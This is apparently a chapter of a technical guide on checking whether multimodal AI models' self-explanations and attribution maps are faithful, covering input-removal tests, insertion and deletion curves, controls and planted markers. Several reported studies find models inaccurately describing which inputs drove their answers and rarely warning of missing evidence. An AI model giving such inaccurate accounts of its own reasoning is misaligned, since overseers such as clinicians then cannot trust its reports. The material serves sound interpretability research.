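An investigator can test a self-explanation if it implies what the model would answer with a different input. For example, if a model says certain words were important for its prediction, it shouldn't be able to make that prediction without them (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*).

That test is too strict when the inputs are redundant, as the X-ray and the note are, so the test has to match the claim:

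| Self-explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| "The X-ray was enough." | The answer stays the same without the note. |
| "I needed the X-ray." | The answer changes without the X-ray. |
| "The note made no difference." | The answer stays the same whatever the note says. |
| "The width of the heart decided it." | The answer changes if the heart has a normal width. |

"I relied on the X-ray" doesn't clearly predict any of these, so it is better to ask the model what it would have answered from the X-ray alone.

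Madsen and colleagues found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. When the models judged whether a text was positive or negative, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when it rewrote the text to change its own answer, Mistral's when it listed the important words, and Falcon 40B's when it blanked them out. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Madsen and colleagues also see no reason to trust free-form explanations more when nobody can check them this way.

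### Comparing claimed answers with actual ones

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim of ETH Zurich applied this idea to images and text in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, a study from September 2026. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models with 2 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks:

- **Movie genres:** The model gets a plot summary and a poster, and chooses one or more of 23 genres.
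- **Symmetry:** The model gets the formula and the graph of a function, and decides whether the function is even, odd or neither.
- **Maximum flow:** The model gets a network as a table of capacities and as a drawing, and calculates how much can flow between two points.
- **Driving:** The model gets six camera images from a car, which the researchers split into two sets of three, and answers a multiple-choice question.

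Each model answered with both inputs and with each input alone, using a prompt that asked only for the answer. In separate runs with both inputs, a longer prompt also asked what the model would have answered from each input alone. This prompt explained that describing an input is not the same as using it, and that an input may have made no difference.

The researchers then labelled each answer by the inputs that reproduce it. If $w$ is the answer from both inputs and $a_m$ the answer from input $m$ alone, the label is

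$$\delta = \{m \in \{A, B\} : a_m = w\}.$$

If only one input reproduces the answer, the label names that input. If each of them does, the label is "either", and if neither does, the label is "both". The researchers applied the rule once to the answers the model claimed it would give and once to the answers it gave. For an invented movie, the result might be:

| Input | In the model's report | In the actual runs |
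|---|---|---|
| Plot and poster | Comedy, Crime | Comedy, Crime |
| Plot alone | Comedy, Crime | Crime, Drama |
| Poster alone | Comedy | Comedy |
| Label | plot | both |

The model said that the plot was enough, but neither input alone reproduced its answer. This doesn't prove that the model combined the two inputs, because its choice of genres may be unstable.

The table shows how common two of the labels were across all ten models, in percent:

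| Task | "Both", claimed | "Both", actual | "Either", claimed | "Either", actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie genres | 14.3 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Symmetry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| Maximum flow | 2.1 | 10.9 | 88.3 | 54.6 |
| Driving | 1.1 | 4.9 | 41.3 | 59.3 |

On movies, 38.0% of answers needed both inputs, but the models claimed this for only 14.3%. They mostly overstated the role of the plot, claiming that it alone reproduced the answer in 48.8% of cases when it did so in 25.5%.

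The models claimed that either the table or the drawing was enough to solve a maximum-flow problem. Both contain the same information, but the models were much worse at reading the drawing, with accuracy typically about 32 percentage points lower than with the table. On driving questions, they made the opposite error and understated how often the two sets of images were interchangeable.

These percentages compare totals, so they don't show how often a model's claim about an individual item was right. The study gives that figure only for two small Gemma models, whose claimed and actual labels agreed on about 42% of the movie items.

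### Predicting the effect of a missing input

In a second test, the model received only one input. It had to state the answer it would give if it also had the other, and to say whether the input it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing input. Ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input gave 80 settings, with these medians:

| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
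|---|---|---|
| Movie genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 settings, the answer changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, it never changed.

The models rarely produced a warning that their evidence was insufficient. On movies, they did so for a median of 11.6% of items, and these warnings covered only 13.9% of the answers that later changed. Answers with a warning changed in 77.6% of cases, not much more than the rate of about 70% for all answers. The warnings were more informative on driving questions, where a median of 100% of the answers with warnings changed, compared with fewer than a third of all answers. However, there were only 55 driving questions, and a typical setting had about nine warnings.

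A model given only the note may report that the X-ray would make no difference, then change its answer when given the X-ray. A hospital should therefore not assume that nothing is missing just because the model gives no warning.

### Prompt wording and unstable answers

Some of the gap came from the prompt, which told the models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing and described this as the expected response in that case. When the researchers removed this cue for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the median rate of predicted changes on movies rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still less than half the actual rate of 68.8%. They tried four alternative wordings in all, which gave 64 comparisons across the four tasks. Actual changes exceeded predicted ones in 52, equalled them in 8 and fell below them in 4, so the wording doesn't explain the whole gap. Because it does affect the result,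 anyone who reports how often a model predicts a change should also report the prompt.

Instability is a more serious problem for interpreting the results. The researchers checked how often the eight open-weight models' answers changed when only the prompt changed, from the plain one to the one that also asked for a self-explanation. The table compares this with the effect of restoring the missing input while keeping the plain prompt, again using medians:

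| Task | Input restored, same prompt | Prompt changed, same single input | Prompt changed, same two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie genres | 60.6% | 59.8% | 55.5% |
| Symmetry | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Maximum flow | 26.0% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Driving | 26.2% | 19.0% | 11.8% |

On movies, switching prompts changed about as many answers as restoring the plot or poster, so many of the changes may have had little to do with the content of the missing input. These figures probably overstate the models' ordinary instability, because the longer prompt also gives the model more to do. A set of trivial rewordings would be a better baseline. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the restored evidence from general sensitivity to a different input. They count both as changes that the model failed to predict, which is fair, but a model can fail to predict its own instability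 without being wrong about which input matters.

The matching rule adds to the problem because it treats a list with one extra genre as a different answer. The researchers therefore tried counting two lists as the same if they shared at least 75% of the distinct genres across both. For the open-weight models, the share of answers that needed both inputs fell from 41.8% to 30.6%, while the claimed share fell from 14.8% to 9.1%. With a 50% threshold, the shares were 3.1% and 0.5%. Under every rule, the models understated how often they needed both inputs, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

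Another limit is that all the main results come from models with reasoning switched off. Two small Gemma models gave similar results with reasoning on, but nobody knows whether the larger ones would. Asking for a self-explanation also lowered the open-weight models' performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and by 18.4 points on maximum flow with both inputs. The researchers took only one response per prompt. They also removed whole inputs, so the study doesn't show how well a model can report whether it used a particular region of an image.

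Self-explanations did better in one test. For 52 of the driving questions, annotators had marked the camera that showed the evidence. When a model's claimed answers pointed to one set of cameras, that set contained the evidence 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for its actual answers. This shows that the models were good at locating relevant evidence, which is a different skill from reporting what they had used. The test was also fairly easy. The front camera showed the evidence in 38 of the 52 questions, so always naming the set with the front camera would have been right at least 73% of the time.

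### Consistency or faithfulness?

Even a self-explanation that predicts every answer correctly may not describe how the model reached them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, rather than faithfulness to its inner workings. They discuss three kinds of test:

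- **Counterfactual edits** insert words into the question. The model fails if its answer changes and its explanation doesn't mention them.
- **Biasing features** add a hint such as "I think the answer is A". The model fails if it switches to A without mentioning the hint.
- **Corrupted reasoning** alters the model's written reasoning, for example by adding a mistake. The model fails if its answer stays the same, since it apparently ignored the reasoning.

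A comparison of the tests on 11 language models and five text tasks produced widely varying results. On one task, Llama 2 7B passed between 1% and 65% of the examples, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers added a hint or inserted a mistake into its reasoning. It therefore passed almost every example in the hint test, where the answer should stay the same, and failed almost every example in the mistake test, where it should change.

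Such disagreement isn't surprising because the tests check for different faults. The more important argument is that none of them examines how the model produced its answer. A model could produce its answer one way and its explanation another, and the two could still be consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and that nobody can establish faithfulness without looking inside the model.

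They propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that comes somewhat closer to the model's workings. It calculates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, using Shapley values, and compares the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\bigl(c^{\text{answer}}, c^{\text{explanation}}\bigr).$$

Each $c$ lists every part's signed contribution as a share of the total. The score is 1 if the lists are identical and −1 if they are exact opposites. If the X-ray and the note contribute 0.2 and 0.8 to the answer but 0.8 and 0.2 to the explanation, the score is 0.32 / 0.68, or 0.47. CC-SHAP needs scored access and took about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it too as a measure of self-consistency.

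One weakness of CC-SHAP is that it doesn't check what the explanation says. If the note contributes most to both the answer and the sentence "I ignored the note", the score is high even though the sentence is false. An accurate explanation can also score low. For example, describing the heart's outline requires more visual detail than answering "yes", so the explanation may draw more on the image than the answer did.

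This matters for their later results on vision-language models, three of which had negative scores on multiple-choice questions. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why models would rely little on the image when answering but use it when explaining the answer. One possible reason is that the explanation has more to describe. The older tests were even less useful for free-form answers about images, where models passed either all the examples or none. In one case, BakLLaVA first placed a horse "on the sidewalk" and, after an edit, at a "city intersection". The text alone doesn't show whether this was a different answer or a rewording.

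The ETH Zurich researchers reply that they grade only claims about behaviour. If a model outputs the claim that it would answer "yes" from the X-ray alone, the investigator can run the model on the X-ray alone to see whether the claim is right, regardless of how the model produced it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a similar view and ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. In their experiment, a second model saw a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, such as a patient of another age. It predicted the first model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. They define the gain as

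$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Explanations from the model itself helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five predictor models into a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the genders were reversed.

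These results show that self-explanations contain useful information, at least for text-only questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. They don't refute Parcalabescu and Frank, since a correct prediction doesn't reveal the process inside the model. But a hospital that wants to know what happens when the X-ray is missing needs only the model's claim about its behaviour, and can check that claim directly.

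The check needs more than one run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a mismatch in a single run may be due to chance.

### Citations to images and passages

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources as it writes. The usual tests of these citations measure only whether the source supports the statement, not whether the statement came from that source. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind. A model receives a photo and a question such as "what's this metal gear assembly for?", retrieves text passages and images, and writes an answer with a numbered citation for each statement.

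Another model, GPT-4.1, rates each sentence as fully, partly or not supported (1, 0.5 or 0 points). Recall measures how well all the cited sources together support a sentence, and precision averages the scores of the individual sources. If a sentence cites a diagram that fully supports it and an irrelevant photo, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. These scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision).

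Citations to images were much less reliable than citations to text. When four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could retrieve both kinds of source, average precision was 71.9% for text and 26.8% for images. Image precision was 46.9% when only images were available. The models also used fewer of the images when text was present. Adding one text passage to five images lowered the share of images that GPT-4o used from 58% to 26%. All four models are now old, so current ones may do better.

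Song and colleagues improved the results by having the models write down the facts in each source before seeing the question. Precision for images rose to 56.0%, which suggests that the models had often read into images whatever suited the answer.

None of these scores shows whether the source caused the statement, because the benchmark never removes a source to see whether the statement survives. Support and influence can come apart in both directions:

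| | The statement disappears without the source | The statement remains without the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | The citation is correct, and the model needed the source. | The citation is correct, but the model could have used another source or its training. |
| The source doesn't support it | The model probably misread the source. | The citation is wrong, and the model didn't need the source. |

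A model may copy "the heart is enlarged" from the note and then cite the X-ray because it fits. If the X-ray does show an enlarged heart, the citation helps a doctor who wants to verify the statement, but not one who wants a second opinion, because the model only repeated the note.

### Using the reply to choose a test

Self-explanations are most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose the model says that the heart's width led to its answer. The investigator can run the original X-ray, one with the heart hidden, one with a control area of the same size hidden, and one with only the heart and the borders of the chest visible. If the investigator sees only the model's text output and runs each version 20 times, this takes 80 runs. Testing the original and hiding each of 64 regions in turn would take 1,300.

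The investigator should run these tests with the hospital's usual prompt, because asking for an explanation can change the answer. The investigator can ask for the explanation in a follow-up message, but the model may then be justifying an answer it has already given.

The tests should also allow for causes that the model didn't mention. If the model still answers "yes" when the heart is hidden, but not when only the heart and the borders of the chest are visible, it probably used other evidence. This could be the note, or a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray that no radiologist would mention. The investigator then has to go back to searching the whole input.

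## Checking an attribution by deleting and restoring inputs

Suppose a search has ranked the regions of the film, with the heart first, the lungs next and an empty corner last. If the ranking is right, hiding the heart should lower the probability of "yes" much more than hiding the corner. Insertion and deletion curves extend this check to the whole ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both along with RISE, and they work as follows:

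1. The investigator keeps the original answer fixed and chooses a reference input, such as black pixels.
2. For the insertion curve, the investigator starts with every region hidden and restores them from the highest-ranked to the lowest, recording the probability of the answer at the start and after each step.
3. For the deletion curve, the investigator starts with the whole film and hides the regions in the same order.
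4. The investigator plots the probability against the share of regions restored or hidden, and calculates the area under each curve.

A good ranking has a large insertion area and a small deletion area. With $n$ equal steps and probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_n$, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{n-1} + \frac{p_n}{2}\right).$$

### Why the area needs a comparison

Here are three insertion curves for a film with four regions, with invented probabilities:

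| Curve | None restored | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", in the attributed order | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.6875 |
| "Yes", in a random order | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A token that the language prior fixes at 0.80, in any order | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The token in the last row has the largest area, although it doesn't depend on the image. A ranking should be judged by how far it beats a random order. The margin is 0.2375 for "yes" and zero for the other token. A single random order can do well by chance, so the investigator should average several.

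If a paper doesn't report a score for a random order, the deletion score can partly replace it. Hiding the top two of four regions gives the same picture as restoring only the bottom two, so the deletion area of a ranking equals the insertion area of the reversed ranking. A random order is as likely as its reverse, so insertion minus deletion averages zero for random orders. Two papers on image classifiers, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026), use this difference to measure faithfulness.

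A ranking can be useful even when the difference is zero. Suppose either of two regions is enough for the answer, and the ranking puts one of them first and the other last. If the probability is 0.9 with at least one of them visible and 0.1 otherwise, insertion and deletion are both 0.80. Random orders average 0.67, so the ranking did find one sufficient region, although it wrongly put the other last.

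### EAGLE's scores on visual questions

On MMVP, the test of visual details, EAGLE's insertion and deletion scores for LLaVA-1.5 were close together, so its ranking barely beat its own reverse. Chen and colleagues report no random order. The table gives EAGLE's scores on all four models, and the difference between insertion and deletion for EAGLE and the two gradient methods:

| Model | EAGLE insertion | EAGLE deletion | EAGLE difference | LLaVA-CAM difference | IGOS++ difference |
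|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.747 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.805 | 0.734 | 0.071 | −0.003 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.782 | 0.700 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.801 | 0.678 | 0.123 | −0.011 | 0.012 |

LLaVA-CAM's rankings did about as well as their reverses on every model. Its insertion score on LLaVA-1.5 was still 0.776, only 0.02 below EAGLE's. Almost any ranking would get most of that score on these questions.

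For the tokens that changed clearly when the whole image was masked, EAGLE's difference on LLaVA-1.5 rises to 0.184, while LLaVA-CAM's stays at 0.003. EAGLE therefore does find image regions that affect these tokens.

### When the test repeats the search

EAGLE's search optimizes the same probabilities that the deletion and insertion curves measure, and it already runs the model on every altered image needed for both curves. A test with the same regions and reference input can therefore only reproduce numbers from the search.

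Suppose a black patch in the corner of the film makes "yes" more likely, perhaps because it resembles a marker. The search might then rank the corner highly, and a test with black patches would wrongly confirm that ranking.

Gu and colleagues see it as an advantage that search methods directly optimize quantities aligned with faithfulness. We should therefore expect large areas from these methods, so a large area is weak evidence that they are better than a method that never used the test's objective. Yan and colleagues handle this problem sensibly by treating the results of leave-one-out and ContextCite, which hide units the same way the test does, as a practical upper bound for the other methods.

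*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimizes the areas too, but also reports other measures. One is the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class. Another adds unimportant noise to the image and checks whether the attribution stays stable. A third adds noise to the model's layers, which should change the attribution, but this requires access to the model's internals.

### Changing the kind of removal

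The most direct remedy is to search with one kind of removal and test with another. If the search used black pixels, the test could use blur or inpainting. A ranking that depended on the look of black patches should then lose much of its advantage over other rankings.

The second kind of removal can also have faults. Yan and colleagues repeated their test by replacing the model's encoding of each hidden unit with an average encoding, instead of using black frames or silence. The results for video and audio were similar to those of the original test. With average encodings, hiding the top-ranked 20% of the audio on Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the log-probability per token by 0.078 more than hiding random audio did. The difference was 0.069 when they used silence.

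The average encoding was useless for text. Whichever random passage it replaced, it lowered log-probability by 1.70 per token, dividing the typical token's probability by about 5.5. Blank tokens lowered log-probability by only 0.03 per token. The replacement itself caused the damage, so the test could reveal little about the passage. Investigators should try a new kind of removal on parts that are unlikely to matter before trusting it.

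*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from theory and examples, that the choice of reference input strongly affects how insertion and deletion rank attribution methods. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore much stronger if it holds for several reference inputs.

### Controls of the same size

Hiding more of the input usually lowers the score more, whatever the investigator hides. This is why Yan and colleagues subtract the average drop from hiding the same number of random units. They call the difference the lift, and they draw three random sets per question. Some of their results for OmniTrace, in log-probability per token, show why the control matters:

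| Model and input hidden | Drop, top units | Drop, random units | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 10% of the audio | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 50% of the audio | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 2 of 15 excerpts | 0.423 | 0.076 | 0.348 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, 2 of 15 excerpts | 0.269 | 0.164 | 0.105 |

(The lifts don't always match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

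Hiding half of the audio instead of a tenth nearly doubled the drop, but the lift hardly changed. On documents, MiniCPM's drop was 64% of Qwen's, while its lift was only 30% of Qwen's. Comparing only the drops would make the two models' attributions seem much closer in quality than they were.

Deleting the same number of excerpts can remove different amounts of input. OmniTrace's top-ranked excerpt had 1.94 times as many tokens as the average excerpt, because an image takes up hundreds of tokens and a passage a few dozen. A control of the same size would be fairer. The bias is probably modest, since an excerpt's size had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the measured effect of removing it.

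Xiong and colleagues used a control box the same size as the region MedFocus selected, but MedFocus had the advantage of picking the strongest of 15 candidates.

A random control for an image scatters small holes over the whole film and leaves most of the heart visible for several steps, while an attribution map usually hides one compact area. Part of the difference in their results may therefore come from the shape of the holes. The investigator can control for this by also testing the map after moving it to another part of the film, which preserves its shape and size.

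### Testing images and words together

The curves so far cover only the image, so they can't show whether an attribution gives the image and the text the right weight. Yuan and colleagues tested rankings that contained both. Their own method reads the model's internals, but the test can be applied to any ranking:

1. They generate one response, including the reasoning, and keep it fixed.
2. They rank the image patches and the words of the question in one list and divide the list into up to 20 groups of about equal size. The list leaves out the chat template.
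3. They hide a patch by blurring that area of the image, and a word by replacing it with a padding token.
4. After hiding or restoring each group, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the response.
5. They rescale each curve so that the fully hidden input has a value of 0 and the original input has a value of 1.

Rescaling makes questions with different starting probabilities comparable. In the example with four regions, the attributed order would score 0.734 and the random order 0.4375. But for a token that hardly depends on the input, the two ends of the curve have almost the same value, so rescaling magnifies tiny changes. If the two values are equal, the calculation divides by zero.

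Yuan and colleagues also force the insertion curve never to fall and the deletion curve never to rise. This favours every ranking, including a random one. Suppose a ranking gives the rescaled values 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for insertion, and the same values in reverse for deletion. The areas under the curves are both 0.325. The adjustment raises the insertion area to 0.375 and lowers the deletion area to 0.275, creating a difference of 0.10.

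Small differences between insertion and deletion scores are hard to interpret. On MMStar, a set of visual questions, a method called ReAGent had an insertion score of 0.505 and a deletion score of 0.458 when only the image was hidden. The main results don't include a random ranking for comparison, so they don't show how much of the 0.047 difference is due to ReAGent's ranking.

The joint test can detect faults that an image-only test can't. Yuan and colleagues' method multiplies all the image scores by a single factor to make them comparable with the text scores. Leaving out this step didn't change the image-only test results, because the patches stayed in the same order. But it made the joint test results slightly worse, with insertion falling from 0.610 to 0.602 and deletion rising from 0.187 to 0.200.

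A random ranking of the inputs is a weak control. Without the words of the question, the model has little information about what to answer, so a ranking that puts every word first and the patches in random order might score well on the deletion test without identifying any visual evidence. The investigator should include such a ranking as a control.

Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the parts, so a map can do well even if the sizes of its scores are badly wrong. Yuan and colleagues check the sizes with a second measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring. At each step, it compares the share of credit restored so far with the height of the rescaled curve, and subtracts the mismatch from the insertion curve. Suppose the heart has 90% of the credit, but restoring it brings the curve only to 0.625. The mismatch is 0.275, so the adjusted height is 0.35. For deletion, it adds the mismatch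 instead.

### Repeating queries on closed models

With 20 groups, the insertion and deletion curves need 40 different inputs, since they share both endpoints. Ten random orders add 190, for a total of 230. That is manageable with scored access, but text-only access at 20 runs per input would take 4,600 runs.

A test that needs fewer runs hides only the top-ranked fifth of the film and compares the result with five controls of the same size. With the original film, that makes seven versions, or 140 runs. For a whole dataset, the investigator can also track accuracy instead of probability, which requires only the model's chosen answers. *Learn to Rank* removes the most important regions first in one test and the least important first in another, and records how often the classifier is still right.

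Repeated runs also need a control, because an answer can change even when nobody has altered the evidence. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) tested a video agent that retrieves frames from a video, converts them into another form and then answers a multiple-choice question. Because the conversion varies from run to run, they replayed each question several times under DESTROY, which scrambles the retrieved frames, and under SHAM, a matched control with the same question, frame positions, resolution, prompts and number of runs. In a hypothetical case where the answer changed in 9 of 20 DESTROY runs and 7 of 20 SHAM runs, there would be little reason to think that the frames mattered.

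Scrambling is a useful way to remove image evidence. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and DESTROY randomises where the waves peak while keeping each wave's strength. A scrambled film would keep its overall contrast and the scale of its texture but lose the outline of the heart.

Yan and colleagues cite this video work to show that models' sensitivity to removed frames only weakly matches the evidence people marked, but DESTROY scrambles the frames instead of removing them.

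### The pointing game and overlap with human boxes

Tests against human annotations measure how well an attribution matches what people expect. The pointing game checks only whether the map's highest point falls inside the annotated box or outline, so a map can pass by chance. If the box around the heart covers a fifth of the film, a random point passes 20% of the time, and a map that always highlights the centre might do much better.

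The shape of the annotation also affects how often a method passes. For object words in LLaVA-1.5 captions, LLaVA-CAM passed 25% of the time with boxes and 12% with exact outlines. EAGLE passed 81% of the time with boxes and 78% with outlines.

The pointing game can also rank methods in the opposite order from a causal test. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, TAM beat IGOS++ on both insertion (0.58 against 0.48) and deletion (0.32 against 0.35), but IGOS++ did better in the pointing game.

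Overlap scores such as IoU use the whole highlighted area, but they also need a comparison. Gradient-weighted attention, one method that Xiong and colleagues tested, highlighted regions that covered 99.9% of the experts' boxes in one dataset, but only 39% of the highlighted area was inside those boxes. Its IoU was also 39%, the second-highest of 12 methods, because the experts' boxes in that dataset were large. In another dataset, with smaller boxes, its IoU was 8%. A box around the entire film would be a good control for any overlap score.

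To compare a map with a box, the investigator also has to choose how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted. Xiong and colleagues first used one cutoff for every method, then tuned it separately for each method and model on 144 other questions. The table shows the average IoU in percent:

| Method | Same cutoff | Tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2 | 26.4 |
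| Hiding one area at a time | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| MedFocus, which needs no cutoff | 37.9 | 37.9 |

With the same cutoff, hiding areas was clearly better than the two methods above it. After tuning, the three were almost equal, with integrated gradients slightly ahead.

Even perfect overlap with an expert's box would show only that the attribution is plausible, since the expert marked the evidence for the finding without knowing what the model had used. To address this, Xiong and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the experts' box, and kept its answer when the editor changed the rest of the film. This makes the boxes much better evidence of what the model used. But very few questions pass (2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B), so the results may not hold for the rest. Also, if the model used only a small spot inside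 a large box, a faithful map would still get a low overlap score.

### Effect on the model and agreement with people

Yan and colleagues keep the two kinds of test apart. For questions about documents, annotators had marked the excerpts that held the evidence, about 19% of the total. AUROC is the probability that a marked excerpt ranks above an unmarked one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni:

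| Ranking | Lift from hiding the top two | AUROC | Top excerpt was marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.50 | 19% |
| Similarity between answer and excerpt | 0.216 | 0.763 | 53% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.368 | 0.721 | 66% |
| ContextCite | 0.389 | 0.743 | 64% |
| OmniTrace | 0.351 | 0.829 | 70% |

The two methods with the largest effect on the model had the lowest AUROC apart from random order. Similarity had a higher AUROC than both, although it ignores what the model does with the excerpts. Redundancy may explain some of this, since when two marked excerpts contain the same fact, leave-one-out can rank both below an irrelevant one. For the top excerpt alone, leave-one-out and ContextCite did much better than similarity.

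Some of the disagreement between attributions and people's markings also comes from the model's mistakes. People marked excerpts that support the correct answer, but a judge model rated only 24% of Qwen's answers fully correct. For those fully correct answers, OmniTrace's top excerpt was a marked one 90% of the time, compared with 70% overall. A model that gets a question wrong may have used the wrong excerpt, and a faithful attribution should then point to that excerpt.

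Human annotations are still useful if the investigator tests them causally, like any other ranking. Yan and colleagues hid the marked excerpts and compared the resulting drop with the drop from hiding random sets of the same size. The lift was 0.211 on Qwen2.5-Omni, well below OmniTrace's, but 0.334 on MiniCPM-o 4.5, more than three times OmniTrace's 0.105. The annotators had found evidence that affected MiniCPM's answers and that OmniTrace had missed.

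### Do the measures agree on which method is best?

In Chen and colleagues' results on MMVP, LLaVA-CAM did better than IGOS++ on insertion for all four models, by 0.002 to 0.011, but worse on deletion, by 0.005 to 0.030. Reporting only one of the two scores could therefore make either method look better.

Such disagreement seems to be common. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), compares published rankings and finds that insertion, deletion and two other removal tests, ROAR and ROAD, usually disagree. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution that can beat leading methods on existing measures. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and it gives little reason to expect more agreement for models that write whole sentences.

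*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents a method that spreads credit over many words. The method came second on deletion with one language model and third with another, but did slightly worse on insertion. The paper explains that when many scores are close together, a little noise changes the order of the words, which puts maps that spread credit at a disadvantage in any test based on order. Its tables include a random order. They also mark high deletion and low insertion scores as good, the opposite of the usual convention, so anyone comparing numbers across papers needs to check which direction counts as better.

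Researchers also disagree about whether people should help evaluate attributions. *Less is More* argues that objective faithfulness metrics, not humans, should judge them. That makes sense if the only question is what the model depended on. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a related measure all poorly predicted how useful an attribution was in practice. A hospital that wants doctors to use attribution maps to catch the model's mistakes would therefore have to test the maps with doctors.

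## Checking an attribution against causes known in advance

To tell which attribution is correct, an investigator needs cases where the cause of the model's answer is known before any attribution method runs. Deletion curves, controls and human boxes can rank attributions differently, and none of them establishes the correct one. The investigator can, for example, train a model to depend on a chosen input, or take an existing model and confirm with realistic edits which part of the image its answer depends on.

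### Classifiers trained to use one input

Hasić and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind to test CMA, their method of dividing credit between image and text using edits that change the answer. They paired images of coloured handwritten digits with short texts containing a number, choosing the digit and the number independently. One classifier learned to output the digit and another the number. Because the text contained no information about the digit, the digit classifier could succeed only by using the image. It was right 95.4% of the time, and the number classifier was always right.

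An attribution passes if it gives more credit to the input that the classifier needs. The table shows how often each method passed, in percent, on 100 inputs per classifier:

| Method | Digit classifier (needs the image) | Number classifier (needs the text) |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 100 | 100 |
| InterSHAP | 100 | 100 |
| EAGLE | 67.7 | 93.7 |
| MultiViz | 57.3 | 100 |
| Kernel SHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 |
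| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 |
| Input × gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 |

Both columns matter because a method that always credited the image would score 100 in the first and 0 in the second. Input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, came close to that. MM-SHAP instead gave the text 55% of the credit for the digit classifier and 65% for the number classifier, although the correct attribution was completely reversed between the two. Small errors accumulating in its absolute values may be part of the reason.

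This test checks only which input gets the most credit. For the digit classifier, CMA gave the image 88% of the credit and divided the rest between the text and the interaction. The classifier may have reacted slightly to text that was no use for the task, or CMA's search may have introduced some error. The test therefore doesn't verify the percentages, even for a method that passed every time.

### Planted markers

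A marker planted in the training images has a known position, so it can test whether a method finds the right region as well as the right input. Hasić and colleagues planted three:

- In 2% of the digit images, a marker of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner meant that the digit was 0.
- In another 2% of the digit examples, a line of text beginning with "Site:" gave away the digit.
- In 6% of 2,182 chest X-ray studies from the OpenI collection, a hospital's mark on the film meant that the study was abnormal.

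They then showed the classifiers inputs in which the marker contradicted the other evidence, such as a 7 with the corner marker, and kept only those for which the classifier followed the marker. The classifiers followed the corner marker 83% of the time, the line of text 77% of the time and the hospital's mark 97% of the time.

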